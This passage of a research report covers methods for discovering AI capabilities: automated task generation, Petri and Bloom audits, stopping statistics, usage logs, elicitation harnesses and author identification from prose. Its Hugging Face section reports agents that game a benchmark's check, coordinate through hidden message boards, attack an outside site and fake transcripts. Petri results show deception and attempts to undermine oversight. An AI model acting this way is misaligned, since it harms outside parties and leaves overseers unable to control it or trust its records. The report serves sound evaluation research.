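| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from Anthropic) | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost about \$450, or 34 cents for each family that passed the filter. All three models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the abilities it found.

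#### Surprising failures and successes

GPT-4o answered 10 when it was told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. The correct answer is 12. This mistake is useful to find because it is easy to verify and a person would hardly expect it from a model that can solve much harder problems.

Another of the selected failures is less convincing. GPT-4o had to reverse the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so someone following the instructions literally would leave "Dog" in place too.

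The main surprising success was a version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about who lives in which of five houses. Lu and colleagues describe a variant with 17 clues that they couldn't find online. But the version printed in their appendix has 15 clues, almost word for word those of the well-known "zebra puzzle", so GPT-4o may have memorized its answer.

They also highlight a task in which GPT-4o had to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. The front view shows a triangle 3 units high on top of a square 4 units high, for a total of 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no solid can match both. GPT-4o said that the solid was a square pyramid, and this counted as a success.

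#### How good was the judge?

Lu and colleagues checked the tasks and the scoring with a survey of online workers who had experience with language models. The workers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts agreed fairly well with the automated ones, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the workers also passed) and recall (the share of the workers' passes that the judge also passed) in the harmonic mean

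$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

so 0.86 doesn't mean that they agreed on 86% of tasks.

The judge rejected some correct answers, such as GPT-4o's solutions to $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$, but overall it was slightly too generous. More seriously, its pass rate hardly changed with difficulty, while the workers' pass rate fell steeply. The judge was therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where an unexpected success would be most informative. The workers may not have been very reliable there either, because they had at most two minutes per task and the hardest category included problems that require highly specialised knowledge.

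#### Easy tasks

According to the automated scores, GPT-4o passed about 89% of the 1,330 families it had invented. It passed all 168 families in the groups for dialogue, legal text, metaphors and recipes. These abilities are real but unsurprising. The groups where it scored lower, such as advanced mathematics (55%) and puzzles (70%), were more informative.

People still have to pick out the interesting results. The survey workers called about 37% of the tasks surprising, too many for their ratings to be a useful filter. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, it sometimes flagged trivial successes and missed failures that they found striking, so they chose the examples by hand. Generating tasks costs little, but an evaluator also has to budget for people to read the results.

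ACD's experiments used single exchanges of text, with at most 1,000 tokens per response and no tools, so they could not have revealed an ability that takes several hours of work in a software environment. Better prompting might also have turned some of the failures into successes.

### Later tools for abilities and behaviours

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, also use a model to invent tests, but try to avoid running all of them. Their method is called ACE. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and to write 8,529 problems with solutions. ACE places capabilities with similar descriptions close together on a map. It then tests a few of them and fits a smooth surface to their scores to estimate the rest.

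The fitting method, a Gaussian process, also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. ACE uses this to choose the next capability $z^*$, which is the one whose result should leave the least uncertainty on average:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{z' \in U} \mathrm{Var}\left[f(z') \mid \mathcal{D}, z\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $\mathcal{D}$ contains the results so far, and $U$ is the set of untested capabilities. In a trial on OpenAI's o3-mini, this rule reduced uncertainty faster than always testing the most uncertain capability, but prediction errors fell at a similar rate with both methods.

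Afkanpour and colleagues solved 180 of the problems by hand to check the automatic verification. It had accepted 159 solutions, of which 158 were correct, and rejected 21, of which 14 were correct. This is a sensible balance for a test, since losing a good problem does less harm than keeping a wrong answer.

ACE is better at mapping a model's abilities across a field than at finding unexpected ones. It assumes that a model will score similarly on similar topics. If a model is unusually good at one narrow thing and mediocre at everything around it, ACE won't detect this until it happens to test that thing. The experiments also used a fixed list of capabilities, though Afkanpour and colleagues plan to let ACE add to it during the search.

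*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) describes a search for weaknesses. A "profiler" model receives groups of questions with the target model's right and wrong answers, predicts where else the target will fail, and writes new questions to test those predictions. It then summarises the failures as tasks in plain language. This can show a developer what to fix, but it directs the search away from unexpected strengths.

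Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, look for behaviours, so they measure propensities rather than capabilities. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short instruction for a scenario, such as a hospital administrator asking an AI system to review a patient's case. An "auditor" model plays the people in the scenario, makes up the results of any tools, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can go back and try a different approach. A judge then scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, including deception and self-preservation.

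In a pilot with 14 models and 111 instructions, Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. In a separate case study, models with access to a fictional company's files sometimes tried to report it to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. An evaluator could easily mistake these results for evidence of ability. If the auditor writes the tool results, a target model that appears to disable a monitoring system has shown that it will try, but not that it could disable a real one.

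Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a behaviour occurs once a researcher has described it. It interprets the description, invents scenarios, plays them through with the target model and scores the conversations. On 40 conversations that Gupta and colleagues labelled by hand, their best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels. They recommend using Petri first to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to see how widespread it is.

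They also gave models ten different quirks and checked whether Bloom could tell them apart from the unmodified models. It could for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model did about as often. Evaluators could test a search for capabilities in the same way, by planting an ability in a model and seeing whether searchers who don't know about it find it. This would give a rough estimate of how much the search misses, although real abilities may be harder to find than planted ones.

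Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for models to notice they are being tested. Anthropic has since released a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit. The new version integrates Bloom, and an add-on can run tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use.

### The searching model's blind spots

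An automated search can only try tasks that the searching model generates. ACD's results suggest that this limit matters a lot. With GPT-4o as the scientist, the broad categories of tasks were similar whether the subject was GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B. With Claude as the scientist, ACD tested GPT-4o on many topics that GPT-4o had not generated when testing itself, including quantum-inspired biology and languages for alien species.

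Lu and colleagues also repeated the GPT-4o search with three random seeds, for 500 rounds each, and got similar collections of tasks. They interpret the similarity as a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But changing the scientist altered the collection more than changing the subject did, so the signature may largely reflect the scientist. Repeating a search with the same scientist therefore gives little evidence about what the search overlooked.

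Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which helps, but a task on a new topic does not always test a new ability. Describing a quantum-inspired language may take much the same skill as describing any other imaginary language. The novelty filter accepted Claude's proposals about twice as often as GPT-4o's, perhaps partly because Claude chose more exotic subjects.

Current models may not explore well. Anthropic found that models were not particularly strong at inventing high-level details and strategies, so Petri works best with specific instructions from a person. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that language-model agents explore by random variation and that researchers shouldn't call this curiosity.

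A model searching for capabilities may come across something important and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested agents in environments that contained complete solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, the agents saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model running a search will follow up on an odd result, so it is worth having people read a random sample of the raw conversations as well as the final report.

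A search can also record a model as incapable when the task is broken. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), reviewers examined tasks that leading models usually failed, drawn from more than 30 benchmarks. They rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one programming task, the scoring software checked for exact wording that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. These tasks came from published benchmarks, and tasks that a model has just invented are unlikely to be more reliable.

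### When to stop

When Lu and colleagues stopped each run after a preset 5,000 rounds, around 20% of new proposals were still passing the novelty filter. They take this as a sign that ACD had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's abilities, but it could also mean that GPT-4o can keep thinking of new topics and will keep accepting them as new. Either way, the acceptance rate doesn't measure how much remains undiscovered.

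Software testers have a better tool for this, which they borrowed from ecology. An ecologist who keeps catching species for the first time has probably missed many others. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the same kind of problem, with program behaviours in place of species. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once in $t$ random tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

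$$\hat{R} = \frac{f_1}{t}$$

Suppose an evaluator samples 500 realistic sessions at random and sorts the model's unexpected behaviours into kinds. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 12/500, or 2.4%.

The estimate can be too low by chance, so the evaluator also needs an upper limit. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), on undiscovered software defects, recommends that testers continue until the bound is below the risk they are willing to tolerate, and not just the estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the problem to AI and uses this limit as a baseline for comparison:

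$$U = \frac{f_1}{t} + (1 + \sqrt{2}) \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{t}}$$

The evaluator accepts a probability $\delta$ that the true value is above the limit. With $\delta$ at 5%, the limit in the example is 25%, about ten times the estimate. Reducing the added margin to 5 percentage points takes about 10,000 sessions, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 255,000. But if the evaluator is looking for one specified behaviour and it never occurs in 500 random sessions, its rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. Part of the gap exists because the general formula is very cautious, but knowing what to look for also makes the problem much easier.

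Someone who checks the limit after every session and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. A simple correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of planned checks. With 10,000 sessions and a check after each one, this correction widens the final margin from about 5 points to 9, so it is better to schedule a few checks in advance.

The formulas assume that the tests are independent random draws from the same population. ACD's tasks are not, because the scientist proposes tasks that differ from earlier ones. An evaluator can use ACD to find as many behaviours as possible, but needs a separate random sample to estimate what remains undiscovered. That estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts behaviours into kinds, and it counts a new style of poem the same as a new way to break into a computer.

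Stopping at a preset target can work well when an evaluator wants to measure known skills evenly. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, tracks how much information is missing about the least-measured range of ability. It reached its target after 244 tasks when it chose them based on earlier results, compared with 328 when it chose them at random. Reaching the target is a reason to stop measuring those skills, but it provides no evidence about skills that the tasks don't involve.

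Before the search starts, the evaluator should decide which users and uses the random sample has to represent, what chance of a new finding is acceptable, and which fields are dangerous enough to need a stricter limit. The exploratory part can stop when several different searchers, including people and models from different developers, have each put in a preset amount of effort without adding anything important to the others' findings. The random sample should continue until its upper limit on the chance of a new finding is acceptable. If the release date arrives or the budget runs out first, the evaluator should report the limit the tests reached, not just that they found nothing.

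*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists what such a report should include, starting with the kind of harm, the method of searching and the number of independent trials. Repeated answers to the same prompt count for less than answers to different prompts. If $n$ is the total number of answers, $m$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

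$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If an evaluator collects 10 answers to each of 100 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tests without a finding are equivalent to about 182 independent tests.

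## Learning about capabilities from real use and incidents

After release, a popular model gets more requests in a day than its testers could send in months, and some behaviour is so rare that it only appears at that scale. Users also bring tasks that no tester thought of and connect the model to tools and data it has never had. The evidence of what happened comes from usage logs, users' posts and incident reports, which are harder to interpret than test results.

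### Why tests miss rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something once in 100,000 queries on average. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/100{,}000}$$

If a model shows a behaviour in an average of one in 100,000 queries, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will miss it. If users then send ten million queries of the same kind, the behaviour should occur about 100 times.

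Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, the rule of three. If something never happens in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, because $(1-p)^n$ falls to 5% when $np$ is close to 3. (The limit of 0.6% for 500 sessions in the previous section came from this rule.) After 10,000 tests without a case, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 3,000 cases in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one expected case in those ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million tests without a case.

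Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information out of each test. A harmless answer looks the same whether the chance of a harmful one was one in a hundred or one in a billion. They therefore measure that chance, the query's "elicitation probability" $p$, either by sampling many answers to the same query or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular sentence. They then convert each probability to a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

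$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researcher extends the line to forecast the worst query in a much larger set.

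For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000, even though none of the original 1,000 queries would have looked alarming.

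Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each, so they could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against a large one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the sample sizes and models tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer who relies on a single forecast could be badly wrong. The errors were more often on the cautious side, with forecasts too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

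Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with whole answers tested whether the method could predict if the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and its predictions were correct in 75% of cases.

A deployment can also be dangerous without any bad query. The chance of at least one harmful answer to $n$ queries is

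$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

so a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time.

The forecasts extend at most about a thousandfold and assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. Jones and colleagues suggest running the method on live traffic, which would help. But like the methods for forecasting benchmark scores, it works only for behaviour that somebody has already described.

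### Usage logs

To find abilities nobody has described, a developer can look at what people already do with its model, but their conversations are private. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's system of the same name, which lets staff study summaries of conversations without reading the conversations themselves. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other personal details. Software groups similar notes, and a model summarises each group. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for personal information.

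The rule about small groups protects people who ask for something unusual, but it also hides unusual abilities. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, a use would have to appear in at least 50 of a million sampled conversations, or one in 20,000, to be reported, and the software would have to put all 50 in the same group. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in the sample and be left out of the results. Anthropic could lower the minimum, but each summary would then describe fewer people and be easier to trace back to them.

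Anthropic uses this kind of analysis for its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. A recent sample contained a million conversations. *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, covers usage from 5 to 12 February. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users. The gap remained when Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case.

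One explanation is that people learn how to get good work out of the model, in which case beginners' conversations understate its abilities. But people who get poor results may also stop using it, which would produce the same gap even if nobody learned anything.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled often enough to see hourly patterns, added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, and reported first results from a survey of users. The classifier is the most useful addition for finding capabilities, because a request shows only what a person hoped the model could do. However, the accuracy of a label such as "working program" depends on the model that assigns it. Logs also omit everything people do with models they download and run on their own computers.

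### Discoveries by users

#### Locating photos

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that can crop, rotate and zoom in on a picture while it reasons. TechSpot reported that users soon gave it restaurant menus and selfies and told it to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) called its ability to guess where photos were taken "astonishing". According to Tech Edition (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model did not mention searching for locations in this way.

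Willison (2025) described on his blog a more careful test of this ability by Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player. Over five rounds, o3 narrowly won on points, although it made the better guess in only two. Five rounds are too few to establish which is the better player. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates in the image files, and o3 detected that they didn't fit the scenery. The false coordinates were a clever check, because a model that merely read the location stored in the file would have given the wrong answer.

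Researchers soon tested geolocation too. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which o3 located people from 50 very private selfies far more accurately than non-experts could. By October 2025 there was a geolocation benchmark, IMAGEO-Bench. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) used it to test a new model on 6,152 images from around the world and 2,928 from the United States.

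#### Naming authors

People took longer to properly test whether a model can name an author from their prose. Users had shared anecdotes of GPT-4's base model doing this. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper noticed the same ability in Claude Opus 4.7, a chat model that anyone could use. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she describes giving it 125 words from an unpublished column about a television series. It named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

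She had turned off the model's memory, and got the same answer for the column through the developer interface and on a friend's computer. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) repeated the experiment on himself. Claude reliably identified him, even though he calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet.

Piper also reported failures, which people who post about such discoveries often leave out. Claude could not identify friends of hers who publish little. When she gave it a friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed other members of the group, including Piper. She takes this as a sign that friends pick up each other's style. One of her readers suggested instead that the model had learned from its training data that Piper plays this guessing game, and so named her too readily. Her own texts can't rule that out, because a model that always answered "Kelsey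 Piper" would have got every one right. Testing it would require a count of how often the model names her for texts by strangers, which is missing.

Selective reporting makes this worse. If 10,000 people ask a model to name them and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lucky hit, about ten will get a startling result, and those ten are the most likely to write about it.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues supplied the missing counts in November 2026, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models a single text, with no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing by the same person. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also found the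 username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of short stories by authors it said it knew well, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown authors. Piper was therefore right that people with little public writing were fairly safe, at least from this method.

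Accuracy also depended on how long the model reasoned. On Reddit users Fable 5.2 knew a little, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest, but on those it knew very well, it rose only from 88% to 89%. An evaluator would have missed that difference by testing only famous writers, and might have missed the ability entirely by testing only obscure ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

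In July 2026, an incident revealed that AI agents could coordinate in large numbers, which nobody could have found by testing one model in one conversation. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

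These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

The agents coordinated by dividing up the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that started the main message board passed its findings to a successor with more resources. While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. The agents also developed rules for halting or vetoing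 each other's plans. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the result would help the rest, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

ExploitGym scores each agent on its own task, so its scores could not have revealed any of this. They would have measured how well an agent attacks software, which is a different skill from organising several hundred other agents.

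The agents' judgement was less impressive than their organisation. They had worked out early how to produce the answers the benchmark required, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to understand or fool that check, which OpenAI had never implemented, as far as the investigators could tell.

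#### What caused it?

The incident shows that these agents could coordinate under these conditions. It says much less about which conditions mattered, and several were unusual:

- Many agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the way the task requires, and agents with such tasks were usually the ones that went looking for a way to cheat.
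- OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, one of its researchers told the investigators. Whether this explains the behaviour was outside the scope of their work.
- The agents shared software that let them notice each other, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. This split doesn't show which model was more likely to join in unless we also know how many agents OpenAI launched with each. In its August 2026 summary of the incident, OpenAI called the internal model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", so extra size is not an obvious explanation. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it trained and used the internal model.

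The incident also can't be used to calculate a success rate. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the board, but the others may never have come across it. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts only from agents that used the board, so they couldn't compare them with agents that found it and ignored it, or with groups that tried to organise and failed.

Wijk and colleagues also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Basic message counts are less vulnerable to this than the stories about leadership and sacrifice.

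#### Finding out too late

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in but that it didn't know which model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its models as responsible the following week.

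There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May, and agents causing an outage of the shared software in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. So the ability to communicate was visible about two months before the attack, but it seems nobody had treated it as something to measure.

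The first explanations were also partly wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A test based on the first account would have measured how well agents steal answer keys and missed the coordination.

### What an incident record should contain

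After the incident, METR called on AI companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. It wants investigators to ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. It would prefer independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) had already graded incidents on one scale for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on another for what it did to avoid detection.

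Both scales measure tendencies. An agent can score high on them for a clumsy attempt that achieves nothing, while a harmless incident may reveal an important new skill. A record meant as evidence of capability needs some other entries:

| Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and any training relevant to the behaviour | People credit the ability to the wrong model, or mistake a trained skill for a spontaneous one |
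| Tools, permissions, computing budget and active safeguards | Nobody can tell how much the model's surroundings contributed |
| Full instructions, including flaws in the task | An agent's response to a broken task looks like its normal behaviour |
| Number of comparable runs, including failures and runs where nothing happened | One success in ten looks the same as one in a million |
| What the system achieved, and which steps people or other agents helped with | Readers confuse an attempt with a success, or a group's ability with one agent's |
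| Who noticed it, when and how | Nobody learns which monitoring failed |
| Missing or unreliable data | Readers take a gap in the logs for an absence of activity |

The last entry matters more when agents can alter the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out better fakes.

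The record should keep each explanation with its date and mark it as confirmed or suspected, so that later findings correct earlier ones without erasing them. It should also cover near misses. Some US state laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but the unexpected messages in May would have been a more useful warning because they came before any outsider was harmed.

Some of these details would help an attacker, so a developer may have to keep part of the record confidential and let independent reviewers see the rest. With the full record, an evaluator could rebuild the situation in a sealed environment and change one condition at a time, for instance by replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones or using a model never trained to collaborate. If the agents still organised themselves, the changed condition could not be the whole explanation.

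## Getting a model to show what it can do

An evaluator who recreates an incident already knows that the model has the ability involved. More often, the evaluator knows only that the model failed a test, and has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the test didn't bring it out.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give those answers, and a prompt is reasonable as long as it doesn't supply the ability. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

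Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so a failed test never quite proves that an ability is absent. Evaluators can only try harder before they give up, by changing the prompt, adding tools, improving the harness, allowing more attempts, raising the computing budget and fine-tuning the model. These methods are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Prompts, tools and harnesses

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, and details that look irrelevant can affect the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

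Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open research problem in mathematics. Epoch AI then ran the problem in its own harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time. Apparently nobody had previously prompted these models in the right way, or often enough, to get a solution.

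The harness can make an even bigger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games that the player has to figure out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open mathematical problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

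OpenAI changed both settings to match ChatGPT's. It kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later saw a similar effect in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results from two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

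| Reasoning effort | Score with the Standard harness | Score with the Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about \$17,000 to \$23,000 each, while the Standard runs cost about \$26,000 to \$50,000. With the adapter, even the run with no reasoning effort beat the best Standard run by 34 points.

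TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing developers' models, but 99.9% is a better measure of what Astra can do, because the adapter used for that score gives no hints about the games and only lets the model remember its own thinking.

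The model's ability is harder to separate from the contribution of its tools in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They aren't comparable with the human results, because the people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The results are still useful for judging risk, because anyone misusing the model could give it the same tools.

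### More attempts

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. A test with one attempt per task would most likely record a failure, even though a patient user would probably succeed.

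Generating many answers only helps a user who can recognise the right one. A programmer can run 100 versions of a program against a set of tests and keep one that passes. A patient given 100 possible diagnoses, two of them right, can't check them this way and still has a 2% chance of picking a right one at random.

Many real checks are somewhere in between. If a checker accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

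$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If $p$ is 2% and a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the accepted answers are right. If the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, the share rises to 67%. Neither share depends on the number of attempts.

The formula also applies to one task at a time, so putting a benchmark's average score into it gives answers that are too high. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems, one through the web app and one in Epoch AI's harness. Each run solved six problems, or about 13%. If the model had a 13% chance of solving every problem, the two runs together should have solved about 11. They solved eight, because four of the six were the same in both runs. Some problems were within the model's reach and most weren't, and repetition mainly helps with the few it solves only some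 of the time.

#### The Capability Frontier

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) combined different models as well as repeated attempts. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. The 82% in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is the reduction in error rate compared with the best single model on each benchmark, when a question counts as solved if any of its 210 answers is right.

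Average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 95.2%, so the average error rate falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut of 73%. Fowler and colleagues get 82% because they calculate the cut for each benchmark and then average the cuts, so a small gain on an easy benchmark can count for a lot. On one Python test, a rise from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% cut.

The result depends heavily on a free judge that recognises every right answer. The score on GPQA Diamond, a science exam with four options per question, rises from 94% to 100%, but random guessing with the same judge would do about as well. Ten random guesses include the right option 94% of the time. The model runs also cost about 55 times as much on average (\$9.34 per question instead of \$0.17), without counting the judge.

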